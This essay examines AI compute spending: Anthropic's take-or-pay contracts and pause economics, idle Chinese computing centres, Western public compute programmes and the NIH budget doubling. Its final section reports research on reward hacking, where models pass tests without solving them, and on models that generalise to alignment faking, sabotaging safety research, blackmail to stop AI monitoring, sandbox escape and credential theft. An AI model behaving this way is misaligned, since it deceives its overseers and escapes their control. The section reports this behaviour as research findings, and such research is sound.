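The contract determines who bears the cost of a delay. Most of Anthropic's largest contracts are take-or-pay, so the buyer owes an agreed minimum even if it uses less. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. If it falls short, it pays Amazon the difference, as Mint's *Explained* describes. For example, if Anthropic used only $80 billion of computing, it would pay another $30 billion and get no computing in return.

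Until Anthropic's usage reaches the minimum it has committed to pay for, an extra hour on Amazon's chips adds nothing to what it owes. Running any job with some value, however small, therefore makes sense, even if signing the contract was a mistake.

Take-or-pay contracts put the risk of weak demand on the developer, but the supplier often bears at least some of the risk of late construction. The cloud company Nscale can bill Anthropic only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted, and Anthropic can cancel any portion of its Microsoft contract that Microsoft fails to deliver. Suppliers also try to protect themselves. When regulators in New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline for one of its projects, Oracle issued a force majeure notice, claiming that events outside its control excused it from its obligations.

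### Why the totals differ

Reuters reported in September that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, and that about 80% of this was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The report, which CNA carried as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, drew on a confidential draft of the share-sale prospectus. After the public filing in October, Tom's Hardware totalled the contracts at $782 billion to $807 billion. The New York Times also arrived at $807 billion, according to The Indian Express.

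| Supplier | Reuters, September | Tom's Hardware, October | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases) | $161.2bn | $161.2bn | Only after a default |
| Google | $111.1bn | $114.5bn | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| Amazon | $110bn | $110bn | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | $31.4bn | $44.9bn | Only after a breach or failure to deliver |
| SpaceXAI | $84.5bn | $120.5bn | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
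| AMD | $20bn | $20bn | Only if AMD breaches the contract |
| Google and other TPU providers, 2028–2031 | – | $125–150bn | Not stated |
| Nscale | – | $44.6bn | In limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | – | $41.3bn | Partly |
| Total | $518bn | $782–807bn | |

The later tally includes three large items that Reuters left out, and the existing contracts had also grown. The SpaceXAI deal was worth nearly $45 billion when Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) first described it in May.

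The higher total is also less firm, because most of the increase is capacity that Anthropic may never receive or can cancel. The first four rows make up the 80% in Reuters' figure. In the later tally they come to $430.6 billion, only $17 billion more, and their share falls to about 55%.

Anthropic puts its total commitments at $895.4 billion through 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, while the contracts in the table end by 2036.

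Yearly payments are a better guide to the burden than any of these totals. Tom's Hardware estimates that five of the largest contracts would average about $103 billion a year after full delivery. Without the SpaceXAI contract, which Anthropic can leave at short notice, the average falls to about $66 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, $16.96 billion in the amended filing, works out to about $68 billion a year. Anthropic needs to keep growing to cover the contracts it has already signed.

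### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Some suppliers agreed to invest in Anthropic when it placed large orders. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia together promised to invest up to $15 billion, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's computing, some of it on Nvidia chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity*. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside its $20 billion supply deal.

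When a supplier's investment returns to it as sales, demand can look stronger than it is. But the investment covers at most half of the purchases in one of these cases and at most a quarter in the other, and Anthropic has to fund the rest from other sources. Its $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 shows that much of the demand is real.

A supplier that owns a stake in its customer can lose in several ways at once. Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its Anthropic holdings in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). If Anthropic ran into trouble, Amazon could lose sales as well as much of the value of its stake.

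Broadcom takes a similar risk by backing the debt behind Anthropic's leased equipment. Under a $63 billion deal announced in October, Broadcom makes up the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding debt and the equipment's sale price if Anthropic stops paying. If $50 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $16.25 billion and the lenders would lose the remaining $13.75 billion.

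Guarantees like this make borrowing cheaper. In the earlier $34.5 billion deal, most lenders accepted 5.75% interest, with Broadcom's support and first claim on repayment. Lenders with neither wanted 8.5%. At the lower rate, a developer can justify buying compute that earns a lower return, while Broadcom carries part of the risk.

### Do the commitments make a pause more expensive?

A developer that pauses training or delays a release loses some revenue. Without fixed commitments, it could offset part of that loss by cutting its compute bill. Suppose it has revenue of $100 billion a year, spends $60 billion on compute and $25 billion on everything else, and would lose $30 billion of revenue by pausing. If it could cut $25 billion from its compute bill, its annual profit would fall from $15 billion to $10 billion. If it owed the whole bill anyway, it would make a net loss of $15 billion.

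Anthropic's financing adds a more direct penalty. Anthropic can issue up to $42 billion of notes to Broadcom at 9% interest to cover lease payments. If it misses certain revenue targets, the rate rises to 13%, which would cost nearly $1.7 billion more a year on the full amount. Amazon's offer of up to $15 billion in financing also depends on Anthropic reaching targets for computing capacity, so slowing construction could cost it money too.

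If Anthropic paused training for a few months, it could use the chips to run its existing models for customers, who already want more compute than it can supply. Its revenue might even rise during the pause.

That works less well the longer the pause lasts. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by use, and many of them could switch quickly if a rival had a better model. It works even less well if the safety concern is about models already on sale, since the chips would then have no customers to serve.

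Anthropic has accepted shorter delays despite these commitments. It put off the initial training of one advanced model by more than a month to improve its defences against theft. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit, enough to cover the $66 billion a year for about two years even if customers paid nothing.

The contracts also can't fully explain Anthropic's attitude to pausing. itbb's *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that Anthropic loosened its original pause policy step by step, each time at a higher valuation. But the first step came in October 2024, before Anthropic signed any of the contracts in the table. Competition may matter more. The original policy let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers refused to match them, and thezvi reads the 2026 filing to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the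 industry does too.

During a long pause, Anthropic might want to give up or sublet capacity. It could cancel the SpaceXAI contract with three months' notice, but TPUs make up just over half of the $782 billion to $807 billion in commitments. A representative of the ratings agency KBRA, quoted by UA.News, says TPUs are riskier to re-lease than Nvidia's chips because fewer customters can use them. Anthropic would have the same difficulty subletting them if its needs changed before the TPU contracts ended.

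## How much national AI programmes can absorb

Governments also buy computing power, mostly for researchers and start-ups that pay little or nothing for it. A public programme can leave machines idle for years before anyone has to explain why, whereas a company that overbuilds soon sees the cost in its accounts.

A public computing centre needs users whose projects are ready to run, and engineers who can get the users' software working on its chips. The chips have to suit the work, and the network has to be fast enough for users to work with them. The centre also needs money for electricity, repairs and staff after the launch grant is spent.

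The engineers can be worth more than extra hardware. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), from CAICT, a think tank attached to China's industry ministry, describes how China Telecom's Guangdong branch tuned a large DeepSeek model for Huawei chips. Output per chip rose by a factor of 2.5 to 4.3, a gain that would otherwise have required at least 150% more chips.

The size of each computing centre matters too. CAICT estimates that training a foundation model with over 100 billion parameters takes a cluster of about ten thousand high-end chips. A much smaller local centre can adapt or run models with up to about ten billion parameters, but the customers who want the most compute can't use it.

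### China's building wave

In 2022 China began a programme called Eastern Data, Western Computing, which concentrated data centres in western regions with cheap electricity. After ChatGPT appeared later that year, local governments, state companies and private investors rushed to build data centres for AI. State procurement for computing centres rose from about 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024, according to a Reuters review carried by Malay Mail (2025).

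Cheap electricity was a weak reason to build data centres far from customers. Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy* quotes a manager who puts the price in Inner Mongolia at about 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour, against 0.76 to 0.80 around Beijing and Shanghai. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so the cheaper power saves about 3,200 yuan a month. That is about 4% of the 75,000 yuan a month that such a server rented for after prices collapsed, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust*, and an operator could easily lose that much by having fewer customers.

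Remote data centres had fewer customers. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* describes western sites that lacked fibre-optic cable, skilled staff and local demand. Training can work with a slow connection, but many services that answer users in real time can't.

China had idle data centres before DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, though R1 may have made the problem worse. Che, in *Tech war*, reported idle centres in October 2024, and a director at the State Information Centre, a government research body, had warned of a glut that April. Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* mainly blames DeepSeek, because R1 matched an OpenAI model with far less computing. Of 144 companies that had registered to develop language models in 2024, only about 10% were still investing in large-scale training.

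### Where the idle-capacity figures come from

Several numbers from this period circulate as if they described the same thing.

| Figure | Origin | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 projects | KZ Consulting, through MIT Technology Review | Projects announced in 2023 and 2024 |
| At least 150 projects | MIT Technology Review | Projects in operation by the end of 2024 |
| Over 250 centres | CCID Consulting, a state-backed think tank | Centres built or under construction by June 2024 |
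| Up to 80% unused | Two Chinese outlets, through MIT Technology Review | Newly built computing capacity |
| 20% to 30% utilisation | Four unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters in July 2025 | Data centres from the building boom |
| Under 5% utilisation | State Information Centre | Ordinary processors in privately held servers |

The figures have changed as people repeated them. Tom's Hardware dates the 500 projects to 2023 alone, while Sixth Tone dates them to between late 2023 and early 2024. The Strategist applies the range of 20% to 30% only to some western centres. An official target of 60% has changed even more. The Strategist describes it as a 60% increase in utilisation in one place and as a minimum utilisation of 60% in another, while Sixth Tone describes it as getting 60% of data centres online.

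The estimates "up to 80% unused" and "20% to 30% utilisation" may not be independent, since both may well go back to the same industry talk. The first is also an upper limit and covers only new capacity. None of the published versions explains how utilisation was measured. The best evidence that the problem was real comes from CAICT, which had strong reasons to play it down. CAICT concedes that loads vary widely and that centres led by local governments and state-owned investment companies have the most room to improve, but it gives no national average.

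### What utilisation measures

Even an accurate utilisation figure means little without a definition of what it measures. Suppose a centre has filled 70% of its rack positions with servers. Customers rent 60% of the installed chips, and each rented chip runs jobs 80% of the time. While running a job, the chip does 45% of the arithmetic it theoretically could.

| Definition of utilisation | This centre's figure |
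|---|---|
| Rack positions filled | 70% |
| Installed chips rented | 60% |
| Installed chips running a job at an average moment | 48% |
| Theoretical arithmetic of the installed chips actually done | 22% |

Chinese policy has relied on the first definition. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), issued by the industry ministry (MIIT) and five other bodies, called for closer scrutiny of new projects in areas where the rack figure was below 50%. That figure does not depend on whether the servers are switched on.

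The last definition is just as easy to misread. CAICT found that effectively using 40% to 50% of a cluster's theoretical arithmetic capacity is fairly good, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Reuters' sources didn't say which definition they meant. By this one, 25% would be poor but unremarkable, whereas a centre with only 25% of its chips rented would be in serious trouble.

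CAICT also gives counter-examples. A centre in Ningbo reports more than 80% use since it opened in January 2023, with over 40 user organisations and 10,000 completed jobs. A small centre in Lichuan, in the mountains of Hubei, reached a "fill rate" above 80% within three months of adding DeepSeek's models. CAICT chose these as success stories, so we can't infer from them what is typical, but they show that a centre can succeed in a remote location.

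High utilisation isn't always good either. If a centre with steady demand tunes its software so that every job finishes 2.5 times faster, its utilisation falls from 80% to 32%, although its users get the same results sooner. An operator who has to meet a minimum can keep utilisation high by leaving slow code alone or running jobs that nobody needs. A funder therefore also needs to know what users achieved. CAICT's figures for a city platform in Wuxi give limited evidence of this. The platform pooled 20 computing centres and had sold about 24 million yuan of computing to 17 companies, which at least shows that companies were willing to pay for it.

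### Why building paid better than use

Much of the reward for building a data centre came before it had any users. Local governments offered subsidies, cheap rent and tax breaks to attract construction, which raised regional output and officials' standing. Shaanxi built 22 large data centres although Beijing hadn't chosen it as a hub, partly in the hope of becoming one. An employee of a chip start-up told Che that little thought went into how a centre would operate once it was built.

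Some investors in AI data centres had little need for customers. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the MIT Technology Review investigation, some companies used the data centres to qualify for subsidised green energy or land, and some sold the electricity back to the grid at a profit. Others obtained loans and tax incentives and left the buildings empty.

Running a finished centre could lose money. Suppose the staff, cooling and network of a 100-server centre cost 1.5 million yuan a month. When an eight-chip server rented for 180,000 yuan a month, the operator needed to rent out nine to cover that. At 75,000 yuan, it needed to rent out twenty. If it could rent out only fifteen, closing would save 375,000 yuan a month. Tom's Hardware reports that some operators shut down because partial rental income wouldn't cover electricity and maintenance.

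The choice of chips narrowed the market further. American export controls restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips, and many government-backed projects had tacit orders to favour Chinese ones. A former manager at the AI company SenseTime told Che that Chinese chips worked only with certain models, so a company that wanted to train or run a foreign model couldn't use a government centre.

From 2023, local governments also issued compute vouchers, which pay part of a user's bill. A voucher costs the government nothing until someone uses it, so unlike a construction subsidy, it rewards use. But Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu offered better terms than poorer places, and The Strategist argues that this drew still more activity towards the east. A national programme designed to fill western centres would have steered activity west instead.

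Beijing tightened the rules in 2025. The state planning agency began a nationwide assessment and banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects. It also planned to require new projects to have a purchase agreement for their computing and meet a minimum utilisation rate. Local governments had also become more cautious by then. Reuters counted over 100 cancelled projects in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in 2023.

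### Reselling the spare capacity

China's other remedy is a state-run cloud service that would sell surplus computing power from centres across the country. The industry ministry is working on it with the three state telecoms companies, and a 2025 presentation by a CAICT engineer set a target of standard connections between public computing centres by 2028.

Queueing theory makes a good case for pooling. Suppose jobs arrive at random and vary widely in length, and a centre runs one at a time. The average wait is

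wait = average job length × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the fraction of the time that the centre is busy. At 80% busy, a job waits four times its own average length. If ten such centres shared one queue, the average wait at the same 80% would be only about a fifth of a job length, since a new job could go to whichever centre was free.

That works only if any centre can run any job. Many Chinese centres use incompatible chips, and in 2025 many of those in western China still missed the official target of a 20-millisecond network delay. Some of these technical problems may be solvable. CAICT reports that China Unicom trained a model across sites 300 kilometres apart and kept over 95% of the efficiency of a single cluster. But that was a demonstration on a purpose-built network, and it didn't involve running different customers' software on whatever chips were free.

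The network had made some progress by 2026. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports that a national platform was monitoring 1,129 facilities and could assign work to 110,000 petaflops of computing (a petaflop is a million billion operations per second). China had 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing at the end of 2025, so the platform could direct at most about 7% of it. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports the industry ministry's September announcement that coordinated monitoring covered the whole country. Monitoring is useful for finding idle chips, but it doesn't give other users access to them.

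Meanwhile capacity kept growing, rising 177% in a year to 2.185 million petaflops in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *중, 컴퓨팅 파워 '규모 경쟁' 넘어 '가치 경쟁'으로* (2026). Demand grew even faster from a small base. Official figures show that China was using over 140 trillion tokens a day by the end of March, more than 1,000 times the level of early 2024.

The token count doesn't show whether the glut is over. If each token took 60 billion operations, as it would for a model with 30 billion active parameters, 140 trillion tokens would need about 6% of the operations that China's end-2025 capacity could theoretically perform in a day. Chips that serve users often run far below their theoretical speed. At 20% of that speed, the tokens would occupy about 30% of the chips, and at 10%, about 60%, not counting training.

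People in the industry describe both a shortage and a surplus of computing power in China. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, reports that advanced computing is scarce while some low- and mid-tier capacity sits underused because of incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between suppliers and users. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* reported much the same in late November 2026, with mismatches by chip model, time of day and region. The marginal return on another chip in China therefore depends heavily on which chip it is and where it goes.

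### Idle by design or by mistake

Some idle capacity is worth paying for. By the formula above, a centre that raises its load from 80% to 95% gets 19% more work from the same machines, but its users wait almost five times as long. Researchers who need one result before they can design the next experiment could easily lose more than the extra work is worth. A government may also want spare chips for urgent problems, such as an epidemic or a cyberattack.

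I would call idle capacity a reserve only if someone decided in advance how much to hold and what for, and if the machines could start that work quickly. One example is a centre that keeps 10% of its chips free for emergencies and occasionally tests that it can use them. I wouldn't count a Chinese centre that sits idle because its chips can't run the models people want, even if its owner later calls it strategic capacity.

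Sixth Tone makes a more interesting case for patience by comparing Chinese data centres to the optical fibre that American companies laid in the 1990s. The companies laid far too much, and by some estimates 85% to 95% of it went unused for years, but it later carried the traffic of Google, Facebook and Netflix. Chinese data centres might also find uses later, perhaps in cloud computing, manufacturing or video games.

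The analogy holds better for the buildings and power connections than for the chips. Fibre laid in 1999 was still useful a decade later. If the price of computing falls by 29% a year, the rate used earlier for a chip waiting for power, an idle chip's work is worth about 36% of its original value after three years and 18% after five. An owner who expects demand to return in 2029 should keep the site and its grid connection, and sell or rent out the chips now at whatever price they can get.

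### Free computing in Britain, America and Europe

The United Kingdom has had the opposite problem, with too little public computing. Its AI Research Resource gives researchers and companies time on public supercomputers. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. The government has also set up a Sovereign AI unit with up to £500 million to support British AI companies. Start-ups can each receive up to one million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour).

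A million GPU-hours keeps 114 chips running day and night for a year. Isambard-AI could supply about 38 million GPU-hours a year if it were busy 80% of the time, so 38 full allocations of a million GPU-hours each would leave nothing for universities. A million GPU-hours is also a lot for a start-up with a few engineers to use. If its data or code isn't ready when the allocation begins, the hours may run out while other applicants are still waiting.

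A centre can look fully subscribed on paper even when teams leave many of their awarded computing hours unused. The number of applications doesn't help much either, since people will ask for more of anything free. The most useful number would be the share of awarded hours that teams used before their allocation ended. A low share would suggest that the awards were too large or came too early, and that smaller first awards would let the same machine serve more teams.

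British funding has also been unsteady. In August 2024 a new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including £500 million for the AI Research Resource. In June 2025 it promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, much like the one it had shelved. This uncertainty makes it hard for a university to recruit specialist engineers, because the machine they would work on might not exist in two years.

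Official figures from other programmes are mostly counts of participants. The US National Science Foundation said in 2025 that the pilot of its National AI Research Resource had connected about 400 research teams with computing, data and other tools. This figure is reasonable evidence of the pilot's reach, but it gives a team that ran one small test the same weight as one that trained a model for months.

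The European Union supports "AI factories", which are public supercomputers with support staff for companies and researchers, and plans much larger "gigafactories" with private partners. In June 2025 the European Commission announced 76 expressions of interest in building gigafactories, at 60 sites in 16 countries. China's experience is a reason to read that figure cautiously, because these were offers to build with public support, and a bidder can make one without any committed users.

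### The doubling of the NIH budget

The best-documented case of a government expanding research funding too quickly comes from medicine. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds most academic biomedical research in the US. Between 1998 and 2003, Congress doubled its budget from about $13.6 billion to $27.1 billion. Growth then almost stopped. The 2006 budget was about $28.5 billion, but it bought less research than the 2003 budget because costs had risen.

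| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH budget | $13.6bn | $27.1bn | $28.5bn |
| Applications for research project grants | about 24,000 | about 35,000 | about 46,000 |
| New and renewed grants | about 7,500 | about 10,400 | about 9,100 |
| Success rate | 31% | 30% | 20% |

The success rate fell slightly even while funding doubled, because applications grew a little faster than awards. Universities had built laboratories and hired researchers whose salaries depended on winning grants. After 2003 those researchers applied more often as their chances got worse. Between 2003 and 2006 awards fell by about 12% while applications rose by about 32%, so the extra applications lowered the success rate more than the drop in awards did.

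Multi-year grants made the stop in budget growth harsher. Suppose every grant lasts four years and the total budget has been growing by 15% a year, about the NIH's rate during the doubling. Around 30% of each year's budget then goes to new grants. If the budget then stays flat for a year, existing grants still have to be paid, and only 20% is left for new ones. Money for new grants therefore falls by a third in one year.

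Much of the harm fell on young researchers. A doctorate and the training after it can take ten years, so many of the people drawn in by the boom reached the job market after it had ended. By then, scientists with doctorates were about 42 on average when they won their first major NIH grant. That age had been rising since the 1980s, so the doubling of the NIH's budget can't explain all of the increase.

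Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) argued in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* that a slower and steadier increase would have produced more from the same money. Their reasoning also applies to public computing. Expanding a research workforce quickly is expensive, and much of that money is lost if the funding then stalls.

The extra money may still have achieved something. *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) compares research areas that received more money because of quirks in the NIH's funding rules with similar areas that received less. An extra $10 million led to about 2.7 additional patents by private companies. The data run from 1980 to 2005, which includes the doubling, but the paper doesn't measure the doubling's effect separately.

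In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) found a much smaller effect on individual scientists. They compared applicants who narrowly won a standard NIH grant with those who narrowly missed one. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to roughly one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of about 7%. Many of the applicants who missed out apparently found other funding.

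The two results are compatible. A grant to one researcher may change little if a rival funder would have paid anyway, while more money for a whole field pays for work that nobody else would have funded. The same could be true of free GPU-hours. A start-up that could have raised the money to rent chips will do much the same work with or without a public allocation, so its good results are poor evidence that the programme made a difference. A computing programme could use Jacob and Lefgren's approach, following the applicants it narrowly turned down and comparing their output with that of the applicants it accepted.

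## More optimisation against a score that nobody checks

Extra compute can make a model worse, not just waste money, if it is used to train the model towards a faulty score. Developers can't directly measure most of what they want from a model, such as sound advice or code that works in every case. They therefore train it on a proxy score, a measurable stand-in such as a rating or the number of tests a program passes. More training usually raises the proxy score, but somebody has to check the model's results to verify whether it has also improved at the real task.

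### Selecting for the grader's mistakes

To train a chat model, a developer typically shows people pairs of answers and asks which they prefer. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and its rating becomes the proxy score. The developer can use the ratings for best-of-n sampling, in which the chat model writes n answers to each question and a program keeps the highest-rated one. The developer can also use them for reinforcement learning, which trains the chat model to write answers that get higher ratings.

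Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates as well as answers that are good. Suppose an answer's rating is its true quality plus a random error, and that quality and error follow bell curves of the same width. On average, true quality then rises half as much as the rating, and the rest of the rise comes from picking answers whose errors raised their ratings. This halves the return on optimisation but never makes it negative.

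For true quality to fall, the reward model's errors have to get worse as the answers change. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of length. If longer answers are usually better, a reward model learns to rate length highly. Training then produces answers longer than any the reward model learned from, and the ratings keep rising after the extra length has stopped helping.

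### How far to push

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured this rise and fall. They couldn't afford enough human judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans and treated its ratings as the true reward. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on preference labels from the larger model and used the smaller models' scores as the proxy.

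They measured how far optimisation had moved the chat model by its KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence from the starting model. This is the natural logarithm of an answer's probability under the chat model divided by its probability under the starting model, averaged over many of the chat model's answers. If training confined a model to a set of answers that it used to give 1% of the time in total, and made each of them 100 times as likely, the KL divergence would be log 100, about 4.6.

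With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed these formulas:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain over the starting model. The constant α sets how much the first bit of optimisation achieves, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors eat into it. Both depend on the method and the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the first formula gives:

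| d | True reward | Answers needed per question (n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 6 |
| 2 | 1.6 | about 150 |
| 3 | 2.1 | about 22,000 |
| 5 | 2.5 (the peak) | about 200 billion |
| 10 | 0 | about 7 × 10^43 |

At d = 10 the whole gain is gone, and beyond that the answers are worse than before anyone optimised them.

The last column follows from the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling, which is log n − (n − 1)/n. With these invented constants, no developer could generate enough answers to reach the peak. Returns would diminish steeply long before they became harmful, since going from 150 answers to 22,000 adds only 0.5. Gao and colleagues tested up to 60,000 answers per question, a d of about 3.2. With the reward models they actually trained, the true reward could rise and then fall within that range.

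Reinforcement learning offers less protection. In their runs, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. By the second formula, the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. A developer that trained for about 2.7 times as long as it took to reach the peak could therefore end up with no improvement.

However, stopping near the peak is good enough. In the example above, stopping at d = 4 or d = 6 yields 2.4, only 4% less than the maximum. A developer who checks the true reward occasionally can therefore avoid most of the damage, and stopping early also saves compute.

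Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 answers per question, then found that it held up to 60,000. The shape of the reinforcement learning curve is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also describes methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model, but a formula shaped like the best-of-n one fitted the data about as well. The 2024 study also used GPT-4's judgements as the true reward, and GPT-4 makes mistakes.

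### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Larger reward models in the 2022 experiments led to higher true rewards and a slower decline. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Four passes over the same comparisons worked no better than one, while four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

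Gao and colleagues compared chat models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one started out better, gained less, and peaked at almost the same distance. A developer that spends extra compute on a bigger model but keeps the old reward model should therefore expect to hit the same limit.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how fast more comparisons move that limit. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for people, and smaller ones learned from between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. The highest true reward that a developer could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M:

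best attainable gain ∝ √(log M)

Ignoring the constants in the fit, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons allow would take a trillion comparisons (1,000⁴). The best stopping distance grows just as slowly. For the smallest reward models, a rule in which the gain grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons fitted about equally well, and under that rule doubling the gain would take only a million. The slower rule fitted the larger reward models better when the labels contained no noise. Under either rule, buying more ratings brings steeply diminishing returns.

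The proof assumes that the developer chooses all the comparisons in advance, without knowing which answers will score well. Developers can instead collect new comparisons during training, on the answers the model currently gives. This should be more useful, because it corrects the reward model's errors on the answers that optimisation favours. Neither team tested this, but Gao and colleagues calculate that k rounds of it, covering the same total distance, would add β × d × log k to the true reward if the constants stay the same from round to round.

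These experiments also leave out errors in human judgement. People sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right, and a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would still reward that answer.

### Cheating that spreads

For code, a developer can replace the reward model with automated tests. But a model can pass tests without solving the problem, for example by making its program exit before any test starts. Researchers call this reward hacking, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines as behaviour that maximises the proxy reward while degrading or bypassing the intended objective.

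Harder tasks can make cheating more common. Suppose a model cheats successfully in 1% of its attempts. If it solves 10% of the tasks honestly, about one in eleven rewarded attempts is a cheat. If the tasks are so hard that it solves only 0.1% honestly, about ten in eleven rewarded attempts are cheats, and further training on those tasks would mostly teach it to cheat.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an advocacy institute, collects evidence that partly fits this. One benchmark study found that models that behave well on standard tasks may start cheating on harder versions. OpenAI and Apollo Research fine-tuned o3 in a set-up where the grader's preferences conflicted with people's instructions, and the model increasingly favoured the grader's preferences as training went on. It is unclear whether more capable models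 cheat more. Two of the studies found that they generally do, each with one model family as an exception, and a third found the opposite.

Asking a model to stop doesn't reliably work either. In a 2025 test by METR that Rogero reproduces, a model cheated in 80% of attempts, both with the original instructions and when asked not to cheat. When told to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended, it cheated in 95%. The difference may be due to chance, but the results give no reason to think such requests help.

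Anthropic's researchers reported in November 2025 that learning to cheat on tests can lead models to behave badly in other ways. They trained models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable tests, and the models went on to fake agreement with their training, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Rogero notes that further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

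Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model. They took 103 programming problems, made the tests wrong so that a correct program would fail, and hinted at ways to cheat. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it was cheating in nearly every attempt by the end of 24 training steps. The researchers then put the model in unrelated situations, including one where it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that monitors AI, and another where it could frame a colleague to gain more influence. Models that had learned to cheat behaved worse across these situations than models that hadn't.

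Two remedies worked. The first was to repair the tests so that cheating was no longer rewarded. The second, inoculation prompting, was to tell the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but it scored about the same on the other tests as models that had never learned to, possibly because it was following instructions when it cheated, so training never rewarded it for breaking them.

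Inoculation prompting can also protect a model's skills. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model entirely on programs that cheat. With two of the four prompts they tried, it coded better after training than before. But the method isn't dependable yet, since another replication of Anthropic's study, which Jose and Stastny cite, found no measurable benefit.

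Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model beforehand by training it on about 56,000 machine-written documents (some 200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model came to describe cheating favourably, even when challenged, but it behaved worse than cheating models that had not been trained on the documents. Its combined misbehaviour score ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models. The extra data did harm, but a developer who only asked the model about its views would have thought the training had worked.

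Anthropic has since run a much larger experiment. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated security tests, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. The model they started from never carried out an unauthorised attack, so the extra reinforcement learning had made it much more dangerous. However, the researchers deliberately left known faults in the environments, and Anthropic says it works hard to remove such faults from its normal training.

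The trained model behaved well wherever there was no clear grader, so a developer that relied on ordinary behavioural tests might have missed the damage and released the model.

### Longer reasoning, worse answers

A developer can also spend compute on letting a trained model reason for longer, but on some tasks this makes its answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to find such cases. In the simplest, the model must say how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. The answer is always two, but the question also includes irrelevant statements about probability.

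Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these questions right without reasoning, but only about 85% to 90% with long reasoning. When the irrelevant material was Python code, accuracy fell to about 80%. Its written reasoning shows that it would notice the distraction, consider the simple answer, and then go wrong by returning to the distraction, apparently trying to use everything in the question.

OpenAI's o3 resisted the distractions but made mistakes on trivial questions worded like famous puzzles. It did better when the researchers added irrelevant material that hid the resemblance. Gema and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded models for recognising known problems. If so, a habit that raised scores in training led to mistakes on questions that only looked familiar.

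In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were the best predictor, but Claude Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress when it reasoned for longer. Showing it 16 example students with their real grades largely fixed this.

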